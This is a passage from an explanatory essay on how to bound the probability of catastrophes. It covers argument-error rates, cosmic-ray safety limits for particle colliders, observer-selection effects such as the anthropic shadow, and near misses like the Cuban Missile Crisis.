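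To estimate how often scientific arguments fail, Ord and colleagues start with retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. According to one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, in which about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Hospital staff make mistakes in roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug doses, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Based on evidence like this, Ord and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per simple calculation.

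Most of this evidence comes from medicine, and it is only a rough guide to physics. Many of the errors were also too small to change a conclusion. On the other hand, plenty of flawed papers are never retracted, and arithmetic is only one of the things that can go wrong. Ord and colleagues split the chance that an argument is sound into three parts:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculation correct)

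NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through an error of calculation: one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The Castle Bravo nuclear test was a failure of the model. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was a failure of theory. He calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is more than a hundred times older than that. He could not have allowed for the heat from radioactive decay, because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity.

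The risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate. For particle colliders, the case they examine most closely, Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it. The total depends heavily on this guess. If the risk given a flaw were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the example would rise to 1 in 10,000. If it were 1 in a million, the total would fall to 2 in a billion, only twice the argument's original estimate.

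There are sometimes good reasons to think that a safety calculation is unlikely to be dangerously wrong. The Oak Ridge measurements showed that the 1946 report had overestimated how easily nitrogen fuses, which made it too cautious. Physicists can make many of their possible errors harmless in this way by choosing assumptions that overstate the danger. They can also look for separate arguments. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The studies of ignition are not fully independent, because they rely on much of the same nuclear physics. Even so, after eighty years of checking, the chance that they are all dangerously wrong looks far lower than 1 in 1,000.

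Ord and colleagues also consider whether their reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that nobody knows of a plausible way it could, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two worries cancel out. The formula becomes useful once someone has a particular reason for concern.

### What a calculation leaves open

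Physicists could rule out atmospheric ignition because Teller had named a fuel, a reaction and a way for it to spread. They could then compare the energy gained with the energy lost, exaggerating every uncertain number in the dangerous direction. The calculation brought the probability that this one catastrophe was physically possible close to zero. The method would be much harder to apply to a new microbe, because its spread does not depend on physics alone.

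Nobody can do such a calculation for a mechanism that nobody has thought of, such as fission before 1938. Studying one mechanism can also distract people from related ones. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered neutrons striking nitrogen, but dismissed them as too weak a source of energy to matter. Wiescher, interviewed for Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?*, says the bomb's makers overlooked that neutrons from an explosion turn some of the nitrogen in the air into long-lived radioactive carbon. This did not end civilization, but it happened in the same gas whose nuclear reactions the physicists had been studying.

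Ruling out the dangers people have proposed therefore puts no upper limit on the number of easy catastrophic technologies. A limit that included mechanisms nobody has thought of would need different evidence, such as the absence of a catastrophe after natural events violent enough to trigger one.

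## Cosmic rays as a test of collider safety

A particle collider drives two beams of particles into each other at nearly the speed of light. Each more powerful machine makes collisions that no laboratory has made before, but they already occur in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, and the most energetic produce more violent collisions than any existing collider can. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, some should have done so by now.

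Physicists have studied three ways a collider might cause a catastrophe. The first is vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its lowest-energy state, a violent collision might create a small bubble of the lower state, which would grow at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The second is the creation of a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. If such matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a strangelet might convert every nucleus it touched into strange matter. The third is the creation of a microscopic black hole, which could happen if gravity is much stronger at tiny distances, as some theories with extra spatial dimensions predict. If the black hole lasted, it might slowly swallow the Earth.

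### Counting nature's collisions

In 1983, a proposal for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine for colliding gold nuclei at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, prompted Piet Hut and Martin Rees to count the comparable collisions in our past light cone. This is the region of space and time from which something moving at the speed of light could have reached us. A bubble of new vacuum that formed anywhere in that region would already have arrived.

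If nature has run N comparable collisions without a disaster, the rule of three puts the chance of disaster below 3/N per collision. For a collider that makes n collisions,

P(disaster during the run) < 3n/N

Physicists usually leave out the 3, which hardly matters when N is enormous. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, updated Hut and Rees's count at the request of Brookhaven's director. They put the number of collisions between iron nuclei, at RHIC's energy or above, at about 10⁴⁷. Nuclei as heavy as gold are only about 1/100,000 as common as iron in cosmic rays, and a gold-gold collision needs two of them, so the count falls by a factor of 10¹⁰, to 10³⁷. RHIC's planners expected about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, which gives

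(2 × 10¹¹) ÷ 10³⁷ = 2 × 10⁻²⁶

The review attaches this figure to "a gold-gold collision", but it covers the whole ten-year run. The limit for a single collision is 10⁻³⁷.

Nobody had measured how much gold there is in cosmic rays at these energies, so Jaffe and colleagues extrapolated from lower ones. Even if their estimate were ten billion times too high, the limit would still be 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. A harder problem is selection bias, since nobody would have survived to notice a bubble that reached us. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later corrected for this.

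The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN collides protons and heavier nuclei. It was designed for proton collisions of 14 TeV, or 14 trillion electronvolts, which is about the energy of two colliding mosquitoes packed into a space far smaller than an atom. A cosmic-ray proton hitting a stationary target needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match this. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice et al., 2008) calculates that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least this energy have struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two main detectors expected about 10¹⁷ collisions, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun, which has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, has undergone the equivalent of about a billion. For all the stars in the visible universe, the total is about 10³¹.

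A count like this also covers dangers that nobody has thought of, unlike a calculation about one named reaction. But it covers only brief collisions between a few particles, so it puts no limit on the risk from microbes, computer worms, or even coherent states of many particles that cosmic rays do not create. It also assumes that natural collisions are equivalent to artificial ones, but they differ in one respect.

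### The mismatch of motion

In a collider, two beams of equal energy meet head-on, so whatever they create can end up almost at rest in the laboratory. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so the products keep moving in the ray's direction. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) gives the products' typical speed in a cosmic-ray collision that matches RHIC's energy, which works out to about 99.995 percent of the speed of light.

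The speed of the collision products makes no difference to vacuum decay, because the bubble would spread at the speed of light however the colliding particles were moving. But speed could determine whether a strangelet is dangerous. One that came to rest inside a magnet or a concrete wall could start absorbing nuclei, while one moving at nearly the speed of light would probably break up against the first nuclei it hit. A neutral black hole moving that fast might pass straight through the Earth. The Earth could therefore have survived billions of years of cosmic rays only because any dangerous objects they produced never stopped here, whereas a collider could make one that did.

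To find natural trials without this defect, physicists have to specify how fast the feared object would move, what would stop it and how long it would last. They can't do this for an object nobody has thought of. Natural collisions therefore test for unknown dangers only if the collision itself does the damage or the motion of its products doesn't matter.

### Strangelets, the Moon and exploding stars

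A strangelet could destroy the Earth only if four things were true: strange matter is stable in large amounts, small lumps of it last long enough to come to rest, collisions between heavy nuclei can produce such lumps, and the lumps have a negative electric charge. Nuclei are positive, so they would repel a positive strangelet, which would gather electrons and stay in the collider wall like an unusual atom. A negative strangelet would attract and absorb a nucleus. That would make it positive, but it could then capture electrons, turn negative again and absorb another nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues knew of nothing that would certainly stop this growth. Dar and colleagues describe the possible end state as a ball about 100 metres in radius with roughly the mass of the Earth.

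The Moon is a useful detector for strangelets because it has no atmosphere to shield it and its soil contains iron. Cosmic rays that include heavy nuclei have been hitting it for about five billion years, and it has not turned into strange matter. To derive a limit from this, Jaffe and colleagues had to decide which lunar collisions resemble RHIC's. They also had to estimate how many strangelets would survive being slowed down, so they reduced the count of collisions by a factor of a million.

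| Lunar collisions taken as equivalent to RHIC's | Number in 5 billion years | After the reduction for break-up | Limit for RHIC's ten-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | none |

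The last row is the closest match to what RHIC does, but it gives no limit. Jaffe and colleagues put most weight on the first row because they think that iron would make strangelets nearly as well as gold and that lower energies would work better than higher ones, although nobody has ever seen a strangelet.

The reduction by a million is another such judgement. It assumes that a small share of strangelets would come out almost at rest relative to the Moon, which is consistent with the wide range of speeds at which other particles emerge from collisions. Dar and colleagues considered the worst case, in which strangelets appear only at rest relative to the colliding pair. Every strangelet produced on the Moon would then move too fast to survive, and the Moon's existence would not be evidence that RHIC is safe.

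They avoided this problem by looking for natural collisions that make slow products. Two cosmic rays sometimes meet head-on in space with nearly equal energies, as two beams do in a collider. Let p be the chance that a collision like RHIC's makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues calculate that over ten billion years these collisions would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of thin gas, so it would contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets on average.

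A strangelet that consumed a star would release enough energy to look like a supernova. If p is the probability that a single collision produces such a strangelet, a galaxy of 25 billion stars would have about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p of these events a year, averaged over ten billion years. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and Dar and colleagues assume that strangelets cause at most half of them. On that assumption, p must be below 10⁻¹⁹, and the probability that RHIC produces a dangerous strangelet in its 2 × 10¹¹ collisions must be below 2 × 10⁻⁸.

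This argument makes no assumption about how fast most strangelets emerge, but it depends on other assumptions. The strangelets must last for the millions of years that a star takes to form. If they decayed after a second, one made at RHIC would have time to come to rest and begin growing, while those in space would decay harmlessly. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, adds that absorbing hydrogen, the main gas in space, might turn a strangelet into something harmless even if absorbing heavier nuclei on Earth would not. Kent's main worry is the assumption that strangelets survive collisions at up to a tenth of the speed of light. The limit depends on the cube of this speed, so it would weaken a thousandfold, to 2 × 10⁻⁵, if strangelets survived only up to a hundredth of the speed of light.

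Fortunately, the lunar and supernova arguments fail under different conditions. The supernova limit would not apply to a short-lived strangelet, but the lunar limit would, because the strangelet would have as much time to react on the Moon as at RHIC. For neither limit to apply, strangelets would have to be short-lived and also be produced only in gold-gold collisions, for example, or only at rest relative to the colliding pair. Jaffe and colleagues call the speeds needed for the lunar limit to fail "bizarre" and the short lifetime "highly contrived", but they concede that, on worst-case assumptions, there is "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger.

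These limits also get weaker as colliders reach higher energies. The LHC collides lead nuclei at about 30 times RHIC's energy, and Dar and colleagues calculate that their safety margin there is about 50,000 times smaller. Over ten years, the limit on the risk would be roughly one in a thousand. The margin shrinks because cosmic rays are rarer at higher energies, so there have been fewer comparable natural collisions. It doesn't mean that the LHC is 50,000 times as dangerous as RHIC.

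### Black holes and dense stars

Physicists expect a microscopic black hole to evaporate almost instantly, through a process that Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s but nobody has observed. *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) therefore examines what would happen if Hawking were wrong and the LHC made black holes that lasted.

Most such black holes would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that form them are charged. Charged particles lose energy steadily as they pass through matter, so the Earth would stop charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV (physicists give particle masses in units of energy), and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. Cosmic rays would have left large numbers of these black holes in the Earth and the Sun, and neither has been destroyed.

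A neutral black hole is harder to rule out because it would interact only through gravity. Giddings and Mangano calculate that it would have to pass through roughly three million kilometres of material as dense as the Earth to slow down. That is more than 200 times the Earth's diameter, and the Sun could not stop it either. Most black holes from the LHC would also be fast enough to escape the Earth, but a few might be slow enough to stay.

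Giddings and Mangano next asked how fast physics would allow a trapped black hole to grow. The maximum rate depends on the number of dimensions, counting time as one. With eight or more, the black hole would still weigh less than a million tonnes after about 100 billion years, long after the Sun has died. With seven, the Earth would last at least six billion years. But with five or six, the Earth might last only tens or hundreds of thousands of years, which is too short to dismiss the risk.

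These cases require an object dense enough to stop a neutral black hole moving at nearly the speed of light. The matter in neutron stars, the collapsed cores of exploded stars, would slow the black hole within a fraction of a millimetre. But neutron stars also have very strong magnetic fields, which bend the path of a charged cosmic ray and make it radiate away much of its energy before it reaches the surface. In a field of 100 million gauss, which is weak for a neutron star, a proton arriving at right angles to the magnetic axis keeps at most 1.8 × 10¹⁷ electronvolts, barely more than it needs to match the LHC.

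The neutron-star argument could still work in two ways. A cosmic ray could strike a companion star and make a neutral black hole, which would travel to the neutron star unaffected by its magnetic field. Neutrinos, which have no charge, could also reach the neutron star's surface at full energy. But the first way works well only if enough of the highest-energy cosmic rays are protons rather than heavy nuclei, and the second requires neutrinos that nobody had yet detected. Giddings and Mangano thought the case was good but did not want to depend on it.

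They relied instead on white dwarfs, the burnt-out remains of ordinary stars, which pack about the mass of the Sun into a body the size of the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the LHC, explains that some white dwarfs might not be dense enough to trap the black holes, and some have magnetic fields strong enough to invalidate the comparison. A suitable star needs about the Sun's mass or more, a field below a few hundred thousand gauss, and an age of at least 100 million years. Giddings and Mangano list eight such stars, with masses from 0.97 to 1.25 times the Sun's. Four of them are at least about a billion years old.

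In the worst case, all the high-energy cosmic rays are iron nuclei, which make less energetic collisions because they share their energy among 56 protons and neutrons. Even then, one of these white dwarfs would trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years. With five or six dimensions, the first ones would destroy the star within a few thousand years. The same kind of black hole would take roughly 20,000 times longer to consume the Earth. Since these stars have survived for at least 100 million years, any such black hole must grow too slowly to harm the Earth during the Sun's lifetime.

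This result is stronger than the strangelet limits. A black hole has to attract matter from a distance to grow, and the physics of that attraction is well understood, so Giddings and Mangano did not need to guess how a strange form of matter behaves. Their worst-case assumptions are also all conservative, with black holes growing quickly in the Earth and slowly in the star.

### A collider seven times as powerful

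CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider could reach 100 TeV. To match it, a cosmic-ray proton would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts, fifty times as much as to match the LHC. Detectors have recorded cosmic rays with even higher energies, around 10²⁰ electronvolts. Cosmic rays that match the new collider are roughly 2,500 times rarer than those that match the LHC, but about 10¹⁹ have still hit the Earth since it formed. Vacuum decay is even less of a worry, because Hut and Rees found that there have been enough natural proton collisions to show that energies a million times higher than 100 TeV don't trigger it.

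*Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) repeats the earlier black hole analysis for the bigger machine. A new analysis is needed because heavier black holes are harder to stop, and white dwarfs can no longer trap all the neutral ones. Neutron stars can trap practically all of them, but even the weakest magnetic field known on a neutron star would limit protons arriving at right angles to its axis to about 4 × 10¹⁷ electronvolts, less than a tenth of the energy needed. Sokolov and Pshirkov also give an example in which a simplification in Giddings and Mangano's method misses up to half of the black holes that the Earth would trap, and they correct it. They rule out stable charged black holes at 100 TeV. For neutral ones, they use old stars to narrow the range of theories in which they could exist.

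### When is a limit small enough?

The strangelet limits became controversial because of how people described them. Dar and colleagues wrote that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their limit allows a risk of 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, which at RHIC's planned rate adds up to one expected disaster over that time, or about a 63 percent chance that the Earth is destroyed. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that lunar limits, some as weak as 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error".

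Kent objected in the 2003 paper that also examined Compton's three in a million. A limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ sounds tiny, but with six billion people alive it still allows an expected 120 deaths:

6,000,000,000 × 0.00000002 = 120

The weakest lunar limit, 10⁻⁵, allows 60,000 expected deaths. Both figures are upper bounds, and the true risk may be zero. Kent argues that nobody would approve an ordinary experiment on the grounds that it would kill no more than 120 bystanders on average. To be consistent with official policy on radiation hazards, the risk of catastrophe would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if future generations are ignored. Spread over ten years, the supernova limit is about two million times too weak to meet this standard, but the vacuum-decay limit meets it easily.

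After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven authors withdrew the reassuring descriptions and stopped trying to say what risk would be acceptable. But they denied that the safety of RHIC had ever depended on these limits. They argued that theory alone excludes the danger, because several independent arguments would all have to be wrong for it to exist. Strangelets are cold, loosely bound objects, and making one in a heavy-ion collision would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. A model fitted to earlier experiments gives one small negative strangelet per 10⁴⁶ collisions, and they regarded even that as a generous overestimate. They added that finding a loophole in a limit doesn't make strangelets any more likely.

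They are probably right about the danger, and Kent is right about the limits. If theory is the reason to think strangelets so unlikely, the Moon's survival adds much less reassurance than the public was led to believe at the time. The figure of 10⁻⁴⁶ is also only as reliable as the model behind it, and by the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, the chance that the model is wrong matters far more than the figure itself.

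Later experiments made the theory safer to rely on. Ellis and colleagues report that RHIC's collisions produced particles in the proportions expected from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees. Copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron, fitted the same model as gold, and the particles' speeds varied at least as much as the lunar argument had assumed. The copper and speed results both support using iron collisions on the Moon as a stand-in for gold collisions at RHIC. But physicists obtained these results by running the machine whose safety was in question. At the LHC, they planned to test the furnace model again in the first thousand heavy-ion collisions. Kent wanted more of the safety work done before an experiment started, with limits on acceptable risk agreed in advance and experts with no stake in the experiment taking part.

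## How our own survival biases the record

The cosmic-ray counts are weaker evidence against vacuum decay than they seem, because nobody would have survived to record it. Everyone who examines the record lives on a planet that still exists, whether such disasters are common or rare. This bias, called an observer selection effect, may also distort estimates of how common asteroid strikes, giant volcanic eruptions and fatal inventions are, since any of these could have killed the people who would have counted them.

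### Counting disasters on inhabited planets

Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, put numbers on the problem with a simple model, which Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, later extended. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happens during some period, and Q the probability that observers survive it. Among planets that have observers at the end of the period, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

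PQ ÷ (PQ + 1 − P)

Both papers use the example of an eruption like that of Toba, a volcano in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose that such an eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a million years (P = 0.5), and that humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1). Of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 have no eruption and still have people. The other 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of them. So 550 planets have people, and 50 of those, about 9 percent, have had an eruption. If the inhabitants took 9 percent as the chance of an eruption, they would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

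The deadlier the event, the larger the error. If observers survive 90 percent of eruptions, the share is 47 percent, close to the true 50. If nobody survives, the share is zero however large P is. Ćirković and colleagues therefore say we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

The anthropic shadow is the set of past disasters missing from the record because they would have left no observers. Whether a disaster falls in the shadow depends on its date as well as its size. An asteroid 10 to 20 kilometres across hit the Earth about 65 million years ago, and life had time to recover and produce humans. But if a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit within the last million years, nobody would be here to find its traces. On this view, the lack of such a crater does not show that giant impacts are rare.

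The anthropic shadow matters most when estimates rely on the Earth's own record. Astronomers can count asteroids through telescopes and supernovae in other galaxies, and neither count depends on what happened here. Small craters also help, because small impacts don't wipe out observers and researchers can extrapolate from them to larger ones. Ćirković and colleagues caution that it is unclear where the extrapolation should start, and that long-term averages can hide changes in the rate.

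### Other planets and the Earth's late formation

We can also look at objects whose destruction would not have harmed us. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that if any planet from Mercury to Neptune had turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter, we would still detect its gravity. None has turned into either in 4.6 billion years. Some planets around other stars block part of their star's light as they pass in front of it, so they haven't collapsed either, and many stars have survived for more than 10 billion years. This evidence doesn't limit the rate of vacuum decay, because a bubble expanding at the speed of light would reach us at the same moment as the light from anything it had destroyed.

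For vacuum decay, they used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Many habitable planets formed much earlier. If something sterilized each region of space every few hundred million years, very few regions would last long enough for observers to appear on a planet that formed as late as ours, so nearly all observers would live on older planets.

Let τ be the average time between sterilizing events. A region escapes for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ), so the number of observers' planets that formed at time t is proportional to

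(habitable planets formed at t) × e^(−t/τ)

The comparison does not depend on how long observers usually take to evolve, which nobody knows, because that wait reduces early and late planets' chances of survival by the same factor. Tegmark and Bostrom took the number of planets formed at each date from a simulation. If sterilizing events happened once every 2.5 billion years on average, only 5 percent of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth or later. If they happened once every 1.1 billion years, 0.1 percent would. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore conclude with 99.9 percent confidence that sterilizing events happen at most once per 1.1 billion years on average.

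To apply this to accelerators, they round the limit to one event per billion years. They take from the Brookhaven review that nature would trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. The annual risk from accelerators is then below

1 ÷ (10³ × 10⁹) = 10⁻¹²

This bound of 10⁻¹² a year is a thousand times too weak to meet the standard of 10⁻¹⁵ a year that Kent proposed. The ratio of 1,000 used to derive it is a cautious minimum, though, and the collision counts would support a far larger one. Tegmark and Bostrom expect errors in their assumptions to change the result only modestly, for example by about 20 percent for the planet simulation. But as Ord and colleagues argue about all such tiny figures, the risk is 10⁻¹² only if the argument behind that number is sound.

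The limit applies to events that permanently sterilize planets whether or not anybody lives there. Tegmark and Bostrom say that it does not generally cover disasters that require people to develop technologies such as nuclear weapons, engineered microbes or nanotechnology.

### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used our species' age to limit how high the natural risk of extinction could be. If the chance of extinction is μ a year, a species survives t years with probability e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has survived at least 200,000 years. The chance of that would be only 10 percent with an annual risk of 1 in 87,000, and roughly one in a million with a risk of 1 in 14,000. They therefore call an annual natural risk above 1 in 87,000 unlikely and one above 1 in 14,000 almost impossible.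 If the two-million-year survival of the whole genus *Homo* is a fair guide, the annual risk that gives a 10 percent chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000.

These limits cover all natural causes combined, including those nobody has identified. The limits could still be too low if humans needed a long time to develop language, writing and science. In that case, anyone able to date fossils would find that humans had already survived for a long time, however dangerous the world was.

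To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a step that early humans had to take before they could study their own past. In the simplest version, the step is equally likely to happen in any year. The limits then rise by less than a factor of two, even if the step normally takes billions of years, because the few species that became observers in a very dangerous world would have done so unusually quickly. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and the step typically took a million, those observers would look back on about 1,000 years of history, whereas we look back on 200,000.

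The result changes if the step always takes a fixed time. If that time is nearly 200,000 years, every observer has a history at least that long, so we can learn almost nothing about the risk from its length. Models in which observers need many separate steps come close to having a fixed time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such models implausible because they make early observers almost impossible. In a 16-step version, the chance of observers appearing within 10,000 years is below one in a trillion. Art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some people in Africa had them as early as 164,000 years ago, so the timing seems to have depended at least partly on chance.

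They also checked the limits against evidence that depends much less on our survival. The highest typical extinction rate they found for mammals is 1.8 per million species per year, or about one in 560,000 a year for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. These figures all fit the limits. If humans had survived the Toba eruption only by extraordinary luck, other species should also show signs of the disaster, but most of the great apes did not suffer a population collapse at the time.

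We can infer little from the limits about devastation in Bostrom's sense, since a disaster that killed 15 percent of humanity 50,000 years ago might have left no trace archaeologists could recognize. The limits also apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, which excludes new weapons.

### Does being alive count as evidence?

Corrections like these are necessary only if survival biases the record, and *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that it doesn't. Thomas agrees that survivors tend to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate would suggest. But their survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and in Thomas's analysis the two effects cancel.

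Suppose, for example, that eruptions on a planet are either frequent, with a 1 in 2 chance of one in any million years, or rare, with a 1 in 11 chance, and that life survives one eruption in ten. Life on the planet has lasted 11 million years, and the rocks show one eruption in that time.

| What the inhabitants know | Probability if eruptions are frequent | Probability if eruptions are rare | Odds |
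|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived for 11 million years | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for rare |
| The rocks show one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for frequent |
| Both facts together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for rare |

Someone who counts survival as evidence gets odds of 72 to 1 that eruptions are rare. A coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses would give the same odds that its chance of heads is 1 in 11 rather than 1 in 2. The deadliness of eruptions doesn't change the odds, because it lowers the probability of the evidence by the same factor whether eruptions are rare or frequent. Someone who looks at the same rocks but treats survival as a given gets odds of 3.9 to 1 that eruptions are frequent.

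The argument against counting our survival as evidence is that we could not have observed anything else. Similarly, a net with six-inch holes catches only long fish, so the catch is no evidence about how many small fish are in the pond. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has holes of that size. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is itself evidence that the pond has no small fish.

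Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who has watched the Earth from a safe distance. Jill could have seen an eruption end life here, so the Earth's long survival is plainly evidence to her that such eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on the Earth, knows all the same facts. The only difference is that each knows which of the two they are, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

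Toby Crisford makes the point with Russian roulette in an earlier online essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks a gun at random, pulls the trigger and survives, then must choose a gun for a second round. If surviving taught the player nothing, there would be no reason to keep the same gun. But a player who plans to keep it has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. This makes it hard to defend a rule that treats survival as no evidence about which gun the player picked.

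The shadow could return if there are many inhabited planets. However frequent catastrophes were, a few planets would avoid a fatal one by luck, and their inhabitants would all find a history without one. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (October 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how common life is. It upholds the standard view that our existence is hardly any evidence on that question, because our existence requires only that the universe had a reasonable chance of producing at least one observer.

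The disagreement resembles one about how to choose people for a medical study. Thomas describes a researcher who looks for ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has died of a heart attack, but this is weak evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found such people whether or not the diet works. If the researcher had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence. People who believe in the shadow think of the Earth as chosen because it survived, while Thomas thinks of it as a planet that we can follow from the beginning, as Jill does.

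Crisford finds that having many planets restores the shadow only if people compare themselves solely with observers at the same point in their planets' histories. It is unclear how to define that point. It could be 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, or 100,000 years after language began. If people instead compare themselves with everyone who ever lives, a long history is again evidence of safety, because few people would live so late on dangerous planets. But that wider comparison brings in a separate and equally disputed argument, that our early place among all the people who will ever live is a sign that humanity will end soon.

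Thomas and Crisford make the stronger argument, mainly because of the guns example, but philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. The choice of method makes little difference to the limits above. Thomas would use the human survival record without correction, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did at first. For vacuum decay, the uncorrected record gives a minimum average interval of 4.5 billion years at 95 percent confidence, while Tegmark and Bostrom's method gives 2.5 billion. The choice matters much more when a disaster would kill everyone and our own history is the only record.

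### Fatal inventions, smaller disasters and near misses

If an invention had killed everyone, no one would be left to record it. Bostrom thinks luck has kept people from inventing a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The dispute about the anthropic shadow is partly about whether our long survival should make us doubt that explanation. If survival counts as evidence, each harmless invention makes it slightly less likely that a high proportion of possible inventions are fatal. If it does not, we cannot use our history to judge whether completely fatal inventions are rare or common.

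Most easy catastrophic technologies would probably not be that deadly. A disaster that just met Bostrom's threshold would leave 85 percent of people alive, and some of them would almost certainly be able to write about it, so Q would be close to 1 and the bias would be small. We can take the absence of such a disaster from recorded history nearly at face value, whichever side is right about the shadow. The exception would be a collapse so complete that nobody afterwards could study the past.

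The shortness of the record is a bigger problem, and technologies that nobody has invented yet have no record at all. People have had nuclear weapons for 81 years without a war that devastated civilization. Even if every one of those years counts fully as evidence, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.7 percent on the annual risk of such a war. For natural extinction, 200,000 years of human survival give an upper bound of about 1 in 67,000 a year.

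Near misses can add evidence when the record is short. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one in 1,000 nuclear wars caused human extinction, the risk of extinction that year would still have been more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the annual risk from all natural causes. This calculation is only illustrative, because it relies on Kennedy's impression and an assumed figure for extinction.

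The record of near misses is less biased than the record of disasters because near misses leave witnesses. Suppose a nuclear near miss occurs in half of all histories (P = 0.5), and each has a 25 percent chance of ending in a war that nobody survives (Q = 0.75). A near miss would then appear in 43 percent of the histories with survivors, so survivors would underestimate its probability by a factor of less than 1.2. The real bias would be even smaller, because many people would survive a nuclear war.

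Judging how close a near miss came to disaster is much harder. *Nuclear war anthropics*, an online discussion, quotes someone who would have put the danger at about 25 percent in many of the Cold War's close calls, but who came to doubt that estimate after considering the events together. Ten independent events with that risk would pass without a war only 5.6 percent of the time, and twenty only 0.3 percent. The world may have been very lucky, or the close calls may have been less dangerous than they looked. If survival counts as evidence, a long list of escapes should lower the estimated danger of each one. The list should also raise concern about how often such events happen, so the number of near misses is not a direct measure of risk.

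Smaller disasters can serve the same purpose as small craters if the large ones come from the same process. For something that copies itself, the chains of copies that die out get longer on average as the reproduction number R approaches 1, so people can see the danger growing while outbreaks are still small. But a new design might have an R well above 1 from the start, leaving no series of small outbreaks to learn from.

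## What the biosphere's survival shows about runaway replicators

Living things have been copying themselves for about three and a half billion years, and none has consumed all the others. This record is far longer than the history of human invention, and it concerns replicators, the amplifiers that are most worrying in the hands of a small group.

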